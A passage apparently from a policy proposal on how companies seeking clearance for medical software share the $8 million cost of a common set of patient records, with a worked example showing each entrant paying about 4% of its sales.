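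The pioneer has sole use of the records for 12 months after clearance. Rivals can apply during that year, so the wait for a decision doesn't delay them further, and a rival that collects its own records can enter sooner. The $8 million the pioneer spent is then divided into five yearly instalments of $1.6 million. Each company bears a share of each instalment equal to its share of that year's sales, and the rivals pay their shares to the pioneer.

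Suppose that the pioneer's share of sales falls from 100% in year 1 to 40% in year 5 as four followers arrive.

| | First applicant | Second applicant | Fifth applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale from | Start of year 1 | Start of year 2 | Start of year 4 |
| Total sales, years 1–5 | $126 million | $43.2 million | $6 million |
| Cost of records if each company collects its own | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
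| Cost of records if copying is free | $8 million | $0 | $0 |
| Cost of records under this design | $5.04 million | $1.73 million | $0.24 million |

The third and fourth applicants pay the remaining $0.99 million. Every company ends up paying 4% of its sales for the records, no matter when it enters the market.

The pioneer is about $3 million better off than with free copying and has a year alone in the market. It may lose up to three months waiting for its group to close, but its year starts only when it is cleared. If no rival enters the market, the pioneer pays the full $8 million and keeps the market to itself.

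The second applicant could enter during year 1, but it would have to spend $8 million on records of its own. If it won $10 million in sales, a quarter of that year's total, entering early would hardly be worth it. So it will probably wait and pay $1.73 million.

Whether the fifth applicant enters the market depends on the design. Collecting its own records would cost more than its sales over the two years. If the cost were split equally, it would pay a fifth, or $1.6 million, which is 27% of those sales. Under the design, its largest bill is the laboratory's $500,000, which is about 8% of its sales, compared with 0.4% for the pioneer. Fee relief would help here, and the applicant would still take the same test as everyone else.

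Products already on sale when the rules took effect would have two years to pass the test, and every clearance would come up for review after five years. The laboratory would also have to replace some of the records each year. If five companies tuned their software to the same 40,000 patients, all five might miss the same kinds of emergency, and a hospital that switched between them would be no safer.
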